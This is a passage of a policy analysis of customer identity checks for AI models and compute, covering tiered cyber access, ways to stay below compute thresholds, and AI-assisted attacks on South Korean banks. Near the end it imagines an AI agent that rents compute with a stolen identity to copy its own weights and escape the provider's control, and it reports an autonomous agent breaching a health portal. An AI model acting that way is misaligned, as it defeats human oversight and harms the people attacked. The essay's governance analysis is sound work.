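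By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with two requests. The first was for a program demonstrating a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, but GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the program and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists that requires stronger verification, built the attack and tried it successfully on a test service. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it wants the levels to differ rather than how reliably they do.

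In August OpenAI expanded the programme under the name Daybreak. Approved customers in its Blue tier use the general model without the outside filters that screen requests about cybersecurity. The Red tier offers models with special training for security work. OpenAI measured the difference on an internal set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. As it reports in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the models completed the following shares:

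| Model and tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol is itself trained to refuse them. Nearly all the change came from giving the customer a model trained to refuse less. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But the result means that most of the risk comes from the decision to admit someone to Red.

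That decision has also become more important. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft even for customers with trusted access. In August it advertised that GPT-5.6-Cyber, unlike the models below it, would help write a program to get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt a browser's cookies. Such a program could be useful to both an authorised tester and a thief. OpenAI was relying less on the content of the request and more on what it knew about the customer.

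At first, the restricted models mainly refused fewer requests than the general models and weren't more capable. OpenAI said this of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. This changed in the autumn. In September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but keep its full cybersecurity capabilities for a limited group of testers. OpenAI's launch notice for a November model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. Customers whom OpenAI doesn't approve now lack access to some of the company's strongest capabilities.

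### Which accounts the checks cover

Someone who steals an approved account gets the access its owner was granted, so OpenAI verifies the person once and protects the login separately. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes verification for individuals as a government ID check through Persona, further KYC checks, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. To protect the login, OpenAI has required all individual accounts in Daybreak to use a hardware security key since 1 September 2026. The key is a small physical device holding a secret that a fake login page cannot capture. Members without one go back to standard access.

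An earlier, looser rule, in force from June, applied to individuals using the most capable and permissive models, who could meet it with a passkey stored in software. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on system resisted phishing. The September rule names only individual accounts. The security setting behind these rules protects logins to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). Programs that call the API usually identify themselves with a secret string of characters instead of a login, and a hardware key does not stop someone from using a stolen string.

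| Check | Accounts covered | What the customer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | API organisations, and other accounts or workspaces that OpenAI asks to verify | Business records, a person's ID, or both |
| Daybreak for individuals | ChatGPT and Codex logins | Government ID, further checks and a hardware key |
| Daybreak for organisations | API projects and company workspaces in ChatGPT and Codex | Details of the organisation and its intended work |
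| Anthropic's identity checks | Claude users who receive a prompt, including some organisations; Anthropic does not state whether API customers are among them | ID and possibly a live selfie; registration details for organisations |

An enterprise applies to Daybreak once, through an administrator, and OpenAI's approval covers the API, ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* steers most companies towards Blue and requires separate approval for Red. OpenAI may ask applicants what defensive work they plan to do and what security expertise they have. For enterprise access, OpenAI mostly vets the employer and has to trust it to choose and supervise the employees who use the model.

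Ordinary approval doesn't let a customer resell access or pass it on to outsiders. OpenAI makes an exception for selected security companies, and Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among those that may build the models into their products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an arrangement in which the partner keeps access to the model and the client gets the partner's work. This resembles the advice to equip the firms that protect schools and hospitals. OpenAI has vetted the partner, but the partner has to judge whether its client owns the systems it wants tested.

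### Identity and intent

Checking a user's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do, and OpenAI seems to accept this. In May it wrote that before widening access it would need more certainty about the user's identity, the systems being tested, and the user's permission to test them. An identity check helps only with the first, so for the other two OpenAI relies on customers' legal attestations, limits on approved uses, and monitoring.

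Supporters can reply that a check can be useful without determining anyone's intentions, as long as it turns away many more attackers than defenders. That margin matters a great deal if verified users also get a more permissive model. Suppose the rates in OpenAI's test held for real requests, and every would-be attacker applied for Red. If one in ten got in, the share of attackers' requests that OpenAI's models completed would rise from 1.5% to nearly 11%. If one in a hundred got in, it would rise to about 2.4%. Even very good vetting leaves attackers slightly better off than refusing every applicant would, so the case for tiered access depends on defenders gaining more than attackers do.

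There is some evidence of that benefit to defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google, which fixed the more serious one. They also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain greater control of a machine. An executive at SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model had done work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks. This evidence consists of a developer's own results and a customer's endorsement, and it doesn't show what attackers gained.

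The rest of the reply is that verifying identity deters misuse, links accounts and helps investigators. Deterrence is plausible for a student or an employee with a career to lose, but much less so for a hacker paid by their government. Wybitul asserts a deterrent effect without measuring it. A fair test would compare attempted misuse before and after a provider introduced the check, or between similar models with and without it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their programmes include no such comparison.

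The case for linking accounts is better because it follows from how the check works. If one person can verify only one account, a second attempt with the same document exposes the connection. OpenAI has tightened this rule. When it introduced organisation verification in 2025, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported for the newspaper *Business Standard*. Now a person can verify only one account or organisation. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, from the market-research firm Forrester, speculates that OpenAI wanted to tie each developer to a single client. OpenAI has not published how many groups of coordinated accounts its identity records have exposed, and the records cannot link accounts that never had to verify.

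A verified account gives investigators a name and a face where they might otherwise have only an internet address. Anthropic will hand over verification data when a valid legal process requires it. But a name helps only if someone can also show what the person did. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for no more than 30 days, so an investigation that starts two months after an attack could identify the account holder but find no record of the requests. Neither company, in describing its checks, reports a case in which a verified identity led to an offender.

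## The case against relying on either check

Sceptics point out that both checks apply only to customers. Even if providers verified every customer perfectly, they could miss a company or government that owns its chips, or a person who runs a downloaded model.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that no platform can monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, and that such models are approaching the frontier. Ansari also cites earlier experiments showing that a little further training can disable these models' safeguards. A group could therefore download a model, retrain it on a few chips of its own and run it without facing either check.

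### Compute as a guide to danger

Another problem with the compute check is that it selects customers to check by their amount of compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute is a poor and worsening guide to risk.

Part of the evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size. Hooker credits better data and techniques that add little or no training compute, such as letting a model use tools or look up documents. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer.

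The other part is that researchers can't predict where dangerous abilities begin to appear, which is where a threshold ought to sit. Their scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict how well a model will guess the next word of a text. They are much less reliable for particular abilities, and researchers often derive them from fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no justification in US or EU policy for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 operations over another number. The US order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but did not appear clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

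Since then, developers have come to rely more on what happens after training. A model can reason at length before it answers, and it can work inside scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools and a memory and lets it carry out long tasks. Compression allows some capable models to run on consumer hardware. Training is also becoming more efficient. Ansari estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. On the earlier assumptions, 480 H100s could do that in 60 days. That number of chips is below the 512 at which customers usually had to negotiate in 2023.

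A fixed threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Providers might then check many ordinary companies while some models that worry officials stay below the threshold.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically, so that regulators examine the 5–10% of models that score highest each year on an index of several risk measures. This could work for finished models, but a compute check usually happens before there is a model to rank. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised the same problem with a US proposal for cloud KYC, asking how a cloud company could know what an untrained model might be able to do. It added that anyone who wants to avoid the check can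 use a published threshold to work out how much compute to use at each facility.

Hooker was writing about rules that subject models to extra scrutiny. An identity check uses the threshold only to decide whom to ask for documents, so flagging a harmless customer is a minor error. Missing a dangerous one is equally serious under both kinds of rule.

### Four ways to stay below a threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four ways a developer could end up with a highly capable model that the law treats as below the threshold. Unlike Hooker, they mainly want to repair thresholds.

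One way to stay under a legal limit on training compute is extensive fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. If the law counts each round of training separately, the original training and the fine-tuning can both fall below the limit. The EU's AI Act adds them together, but Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether to do so. Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore small amounts and count anything above 15%. They chose this figure because a standard scaling law predicts that about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's errors by 2%, which is enough to distinguish from chance.

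Developers can also build on earlier models. Distillation and similar methods can produce a model of comparable ability with as little as a tenth of the compute. A company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and sell only the smaller model that learned from it. Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding blank parameters and training those, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

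Finally, a developer can train a model less and use more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for roughly 100 times less training. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform about as well as one trained with 10^26. They suspect that the expense would deter many developers, though it would matter much less to someone who needs a few good answers than to a company with millions of users. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the gains can level off, so a model of GPT-4's standard might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute per answer.

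Egan and Heim's scheme closes some of these gaps, because two rounds of training on one account would count towards the same total. But the total leaves out work that others have already done, such as training a model that the customer then downloads and enlarges. A newcomer with little money has good reason to start from such a model.

### Controls on models in use

If more of a model's ability depends on how people run it, regulators could pay more attention to finished models. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for doing this, including metering requests, filtering answers and cutting off customers, and rated how ready each one is:

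| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The idea exists only in research | 1 |

The top rating means only that the basic technology is in commercial use. It doesn't guarantee that the technology would satisfy a regulator or stop a determined adversary. The evidence comes from the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which Ansari searched by keyword and did not read in full.

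A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. The weighted kappa is 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The unweighted kappa, which treats any difference as full disagreement, is 0.53. With so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

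Nobody repeated the ratings that matter most to sceptics, which concern how each mechanism would fare against different adversaries. Ansari considered developers, deployers (whoever runs the model for others), users, and people who fine-tune it, each at three levels of capability. The results for users and deployers were:

| Adversary | Capability | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 | Rating of the identity mechanism |
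|---|---|---|---|
| User | Low | 13 | Adequate |
| User | Medium | 6 | Partial |
| User | High | 3 | Inadequate |
| Deployer | Low | 9 | Adequate |
| Deployer | Medium | 2 | Partial |
| Deployer | High | 0 | Inadequate |

Against a highly capable deployer, which is in effect a state, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three give partial protection. This follows almost directly from Ansari's description of the adversary, since no company's logs or bans apply to a state that runs models on its own servers. The fall from 13 to 3 among users weakens the case for an API check more, because users still have to go through the provider.

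The identity mechanism covers authenticated accounts and traceable requests, which Ansari distinguishes from "full regulatory KYC". A provider can implement it without asking every customer for a passport. The ratings therefore don't measure how well a document check or a search for beneficial owners would work. Either might work better against an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence service can supply genuine passports and registered companies.

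*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by the same author, rated KYC for compute customers as near-term, one step less ready, and named coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

### Two privacy objections

A compute check like the one Egan and Heim propose would require a small number of companies to provide a lot of personal information about their owners and key staff, some of which could reach the government. Officials would also learn who was building large models, and could use that knowledge to favour or obstruct particular companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports using compute as a point of control but warns that some approaches could centralise control over an increasingly important technology. It proposes limiting such measures to AI chips to reduce the effect on individuals. The intrusion is also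 limited because a provider can count chip-hours without reading a customer's code or data.

Privacy is a more serious objection to the API check than to the compute check, because the API check affects far more people and intrudes more on their private lives, especially if providers extend verification to everyday use. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need. Providers already monitor queries, but an identity check attaches a verified name to what they find. Someone who would ask a model about an illness from an anonymous account might not do so after submitting a passport. Customers also may not control how long the record is kept. For certain models from other developers, Google's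 cloud service logs prompts and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy.

### Regulating companies and chips instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would place duties on large AI developers as companies. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on general-purpose AI development above a set amount, and give $1 billion as an illustration.

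They use OpenAI's o1-mini to show what is wrong with regulating by training compute. This small reasoning model, released in 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also doubt that officials can keep a definition of training compute up to date. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate training data. A company's annual spending changes more slowly and is easier to follow. Duties on the company could also address dangers that don't depend on model size, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

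Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify the duties their proposal would impose, so a legislature could require large developers to verify their API customers. But the proposal is meant for the five to ten American companies at the frontier, which the government can already identify, while a compute check is meant to find developers it doesn't know about. Even a newcomer that used 4 × 10^26 operations in total, including experiments, would spend only about $560 million on chips at $2 per chip-hour, well below the proposal's spending trigger.

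Controls on chips could reach some of the actors that both checks miss. Unlike an export rule, a control built into a chip would stay with it after a sale. In one design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews, a chip's allowance runs down as it computes, and security circuits spread across the chip check its licence. These circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

Such controls would take years to put in place. The same paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Chips without the controls would remain in use during those five and a half to eight years. A control on specialised AI chips also would not stop someone from running a small open-weight model on an ordinary laptop.

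### The reply from defenders

Defenders of customer checks can accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports thresholds but describes them as insufficient on their own. Defenders can reply that partial coverage still makes misuse harder and leaves records. To avoid both checks, a developer has to buy and house its own chips, or settle for an open-weight model and learn how to adapt it. Some people will lack the money or skill, and others will be careless enough to use a verified account.

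*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lends some support to the argument about records, arguing that requiring developers to register above a cost or compute threshold would greatly improve a government's view of the frontier, with little downside. The reasoning carries over to large compute contracts, even though registering developers differs from checking customers, because an identity check is a very small burden for a company spending $100 million on chips. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary and catch too many developers, but it doesn't address capable models that fall below them.

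There is less evidence that the checks make misuse harder. Ansari rates account identity as working well against the least capable adversaries, which fits the claim, but the ratings are one author's theoretical judgements about the systems.

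## Which actors and harms each check reaches

Supporters of the two checks disagree partly because they worry about different customers. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with a chatbot buys a few dollars' worth of queries, while a laboratory training a frontier model buys tens of millions of chip-hours.

The table assumes that both checks work as their supporters intend, with model providers verifying every account and monitoring requests, and compute providers verifying any customer whose use reaches 10^26 operations. The columns show whether the provider learns who the actor is, can see the harmful act, and could stop it in time. The entries are inferred from how the checks work, not from trials.

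| Actor | API: who | API: act | API: in time | Compute: who | Compute: act | Compute: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone offender | Yes | Often | Often | No | No | No |
| Criminal group | One member or a front | Often | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| State hacking unit | Usually a front | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Company training a frontier model | No | No | No | Yes, if it rents its chips | Only the size of the run | Yes, if someone knows of the danger |
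| Foreign laboratory renting chips abroad | No | No | No | The laboratory or its front | Only the size of the run | Yes, if someone knows of the danger |
| Group fine-tuning or hosting an open-weight model | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Insider at a developer | No | No | No | Only the employer | No | No |
| AI agent renting compute for itself | Its account holder, if it runs on a hosted model | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No |

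An API check catches lone offenders most easily, because the account is probably in the offender's own name. A criminal group needs only one member with a clean record to open an account. The provider may still notice harmful requests, but a group can divide the work among several accounts so that each looks innocent.

A state hacking unit can get genuine identity documents in false names, so the provider may learn only a false identity. The provider may still see some of the unit's work, since state hackers also use commercial models. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a group that attacked several high-value targets using ARTEX, a Chinese hacking tool, along with DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike uses the name "Panda" for groups it links to China. But a unit that loses its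 account can run a model on its own machines. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had experimented with this.

The frontier company and the foreign laboratory look much the same to a compute provider, but the government learns different things from checking them. Officials usually know the leading domestic developers already, so the check mostly helps them confirm what those companies tell them. Egan and Heim suggested using it to see whether the companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. With a foreign laboratory, officials might learn from the check that the customer exists.

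Neither check does much against a group that adapts an open-weight model, because fine-tuning normally takes too little compute to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards but, as Ansari notes, not the controls on a platform that hosts it, so a group that rents space on such a platform might still face some restrictions.

An insider at a developer reaches the model through internal tools, not as a customer, and reaches the chips through the employer's account, so the compute provider sees a familiar company's usual activity. If the insider copies the weights and leaves, the stolen model is as hard to control as an open-weight one. The relevant defences are staff vetting and internal security.

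### Why small harms stay below a training threshold

Cyberattacks, fraud and help with biological weapons all usually involve querying a finished model, which takes very little compute. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. A model using 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At that rate, 10^26 operations would produce about 500 trillion tokens, which is more than any fraudster needs.

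The price is correspondingly low. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Hacking takes more compute because the model has to try many approaches and read the results. The best measure of its cost is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike the network in the institute's April test, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports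 that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute.

The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The $168 figure is therefore closer to what an attacker might pay after getting a version that doesn't refuse, not the price of hacking a real company with the public version. That makes it relevant to the API check, because developers such as OpenAI use identity to decide who gets their less restricted security models.

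The conditions hardly matter for the compute check. If the whole $168 were spent on H100 chips at $2 an hour, it would buy 84 chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. An attacker would have to repeat the break-in more than 800,000 times to reach 10^26. Real defenders might make an attack a hundred times more expensive, but it would still fall thousands of times short of 10^26 operations.

These sums also limit how thorough an API check can be. A provider can reasonably spend less than $2 on an ID check for a customer who spends $168. But investigating who owns the customer, as Egan and Heim proposed for large compute contracts, would cost far more than the sale brings in. Providers could afford it only for the few customers who want the most dangerous capabilities.

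If a break-in can take a little over five hours, a provider that reviews suspicious accounts once a day may not find the attack until it is over. Automated monitoring could stop it sooner. The identity check helps before the attack by keeping some people away from the model, and afterwards by giving investigators a name.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI to break into South Korean banks and other financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 6 October that the data of at least 68,000 people had leaked from at least seven institutions. The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Shinhan Bank alone lost the details of about 25,000 customers. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Reuters, in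 Claims Journal, 2026) counted at least nine banks among the targets.

CrowdStrike published the findings of its investigation on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer had released free on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier in the year. ARTEX searches networks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It contains no language model, so it has to send its requests to an outside one. Its GitHub page carried a warning not to try it on live systems.

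The models came from several companies. According to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with two models from other companies: GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, an American model.

Several news reports said that the attacker had also used Claude itself, for instance to ask where criminals sell Korean data. But users can connect Claude Code, a program on their own computers, to other companies' models, so a record of a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Claude answered or that the attacker was an Anthropic customer. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that it is unclear which model handled the remaining sessions. Anthropic did not respond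 to Reuters' request for comment.

According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike identified two servers, one that ran ARTEX and probably carried out the attacks, and another in Hong Kong that was the attacker's main base. Neither needed AI chips for this work because the models ran elsewhere.

CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to one internet address, where the attacker had carelessly left a folder open to anyone. A document in it contained instructions in Chinese for the AI and the address of the Hong Kong server. That server also had open folders, which held records of Claude Code sessions and the settings for ARTEX. In one session, the user had asked for a CV presenting them as a security researcher and given a Telegram account, an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province.

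These details may not be the attacker's. The user had earlier given a birth date in 2007, which doesn't fit someone aged 26. Reuters called a phone number from the report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that nobody had named or charged a suspect when CrowdStrike's findings came out.

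The compute check would not have applied. The attacker trained no model and did not need to rent AI chips, and two ordinary servers fall far below any proposed threshold. A rule requiring every hosting company to identify its customers might have revealed who rented the Hong Kong server, but that rule would be much broader than the one Egan and Heim proposed.

An API check could have applied, though perhaps not at the company that made the model. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, even a perfect check by DeepSeek would have identified only the reseller, and the reseller would have had to check the attacker. The attacker could also have switched among at least three developers' models, so a strict check at one developer would not have been enough.

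Verifying the user's name wouldn't have stopped the attacks by itself. Someone would have had to notice that ARTEX was probing live banking systems and ask whether the user had the banks' permission. A provider that verified security customers and asked them which systems they meant to test would have had grounds to refuse. The breaches came to light on 30 September and the campaign ran into October, so a provider that could connect the servers to an account might also have stopped the campaign midway.

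Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, draws the opposite lesson. Avis argues that because the suspect had left personal details in open folders, no register of AI users would have done better at finding him. This is a fair warning against using the case to justify identity checks for everyone. But CrowdStrike couldn't confirm whose details they were, and a verified account might have helped settle that. The next attacker may also not leave personal details exposed.

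Companies did respond. Avis reports that on 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets organisations apply for one of three levels of access to security capabilities that its everyday models mostly block. Anthropic verifies every applicant and keeps customers' data to watch for misuse, and the US government helps review the highest level. The programme could keep a similar attacker away from Anthropic's most useful models, but it has no effect on DeepSeek's.

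ARTEX's developer stopped releasing the tool's code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that English and Korean versions by other people are still available. The developer had no customers to verify, only people who had downloaded a free program.

### Fraud and biological weapons

After the bank attacks, South Korea's financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams. A criminal with the stolen data could ask a model to write a message to a borrower that names the correct loan amount and bank. A bank employee might make the same request, so the model provider can read it in full and have no reason to object.

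Genians similarly found polished documents about finance and virtual assets that hackers had apparently written with generative AI. The documents resembled ordinary business material and were used to trick people into opening malicious files. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that North Korean groups had stolen billions in digital assets in 2025 while using AI to deceive people on an industrial scale, although this doesn't show how much of the theft depended on AI.

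Fraud may be easier to detect from the volume of an account's requests than from their content. A provider has reason to investigate if one account writes letters to thousands of borrowers at different banks. An identity check makes it harder to spread those letters over hundreds of accounts, particularly if each person can verify only one. The check does little against a small, careful fraud, which the victim or the bank will probably notice before the model provider does.

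Help with biological weapons is easier to recognise, because fewer people have a good reason to ask for it. It can be just as cheap. At Fortune's prices, 75,000 words of advice would cost about $5 from Fable and 9 cents from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The user would still need materials, equipment and skill, so months might pass between the advice and any attack, but the provider could use that time only to alert the authorities. It can't take an answer back, so it has to check the user's credentials before the model replies.

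The compute check could matter in one biological case, when a group trains a specialised model on biological data. The revoked US executive order set its threshold for such models at 10^23 operations. A run of that size takes 48 H100s for 60 days and costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A check that starts at 10^26 operations would miss this run, which is a thousand times smaller.

Lowering the threshold for biology alone wouldn't solve this, because a compute provider can't see the training data. It would have to trust the customer's description or verify everyone who used 10^23 operations. Verifying everyone would include many businesses and research groups that have nothing to do with biology.

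### Military use and dangerous new models

One of the main reasons for proposing a compute check was that a foreign military could benefit from renting chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Egan and Heim weren't concerned about a handful of chips, which they thought would give China no advantage over what it already had. On that view, the danger grows with the amount of compute, so it makes sense to check large customers.

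Some military tools need much less compute. A model that picks out vehicles in drone footage can be small enough to train on a modest number of chips, and an army can adapt an open-weight model for planning or translation. A compute check would miss both unless the threshold were very low. An API check might catch a military unit that queries a commercial model under its own name, but a question about fuel deliveries looks the same whether an army or a haulage company asks it.

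The compute check has its clearest advantage against the development of a dangerous new model. A model provider learns nothing about a rival's training run unless the rival collects answers from the provider's API for distillation. A compute provider knows about a very large run from the start and has weeks to act. Egan and Heim also expected the check to give officials early warning of sudden advances and let them identify which companies to talk to about the risks.

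The usefulness of that warning depends on how well officials can judge what the customer is building, which may not be clear until the customer tests the model. If the customer refused to run tests or share the results, officials could ask the provider to suspend access, but they would be acting on suspicion.

### An AI agent as the customer

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more compute so that it can copy itself. They want providers to make sure that whoever rents compute is a legitimate legal entity. An AI agent isn't one, so it would fail this check if it applied honestly in its own name.

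The scheme in the rest of the paper wouldn't catch such an agent, because it applies only to customers who use enormous amounts of compute. An agent might need only a few chips to run another copy of itself. A light identity check on every AI chip rental would suit this case better than a thorough check on the largest customers, although the agent might pass it by using a stolen identity or paying a person to apply.

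The API check also stops working once an agent has copied the model's weights to rented chips, because the agent no longer needs the API. While the agent runs on a hosted model, it has to send every step of its work through the provider, which knows whose account it is and can switch it off. The developer's best chance to stop the agent is therefore before it copies the weights.

A more ordinary agent rents chips because its owner told it to, using the owner's account. Both checks then identify the owner, which helps hold someone responsible if something goes wrong. But verifying the owner doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well. Australia says an autonomous OpenAI agent breached a government health statistics portal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal. Preventing such a breach depends on limiting what the agent can do and on having someone watch it.

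## How many providers and customers must be covered

The South Korean attacks showed that a strict check at one company may not keep a determined user out. How many companies would have to take part depends on how concentrated the market is and how much a customer can still do with a seller outside the scheme.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has the largest share, with about 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures. They convert every chip into "H100-equivalents" by its peak speed, which is a rough guide to how useful the chip is.

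A rule for five companies might therefore seem to cover most of the problem, but owning chips is different from renting them out. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, Meta has no cloud business, and Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers. For a check on rentals, it matters more where AI developers get their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

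| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its own |

The margins of error are wide. Google DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. On the median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic account for just under half of the total. A check on rentals alone would miss most of the rest.

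The compute check is most useful for finding customers that officials don't already know about. These customers have plenty of capacity to choose from, because most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories.

### One willing seller is enough

A scheme that covers providers with 95% of the rental market may check far fewer than 95% of dangerous customers, because a customer who expects to fail the check will look for a provider in the remaining 5% and needs to find only one. This is the weakest-provider problem. The share of the market covered can therefore be a very poor measure of how many dangerous customers are checked, even though it shows how many ordinary customers are.

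Covering most of the AI compute rental market requires far fewer providers than covering all of it. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), research firm SemiAnalysis's survey of companies that rent out AI chips, tracked 209 providers, up from 124 a year earlier. The 84 it rated made up 95% of the market by volume. A scheme limited to those 84 would leave out the other 125 tracked providers.

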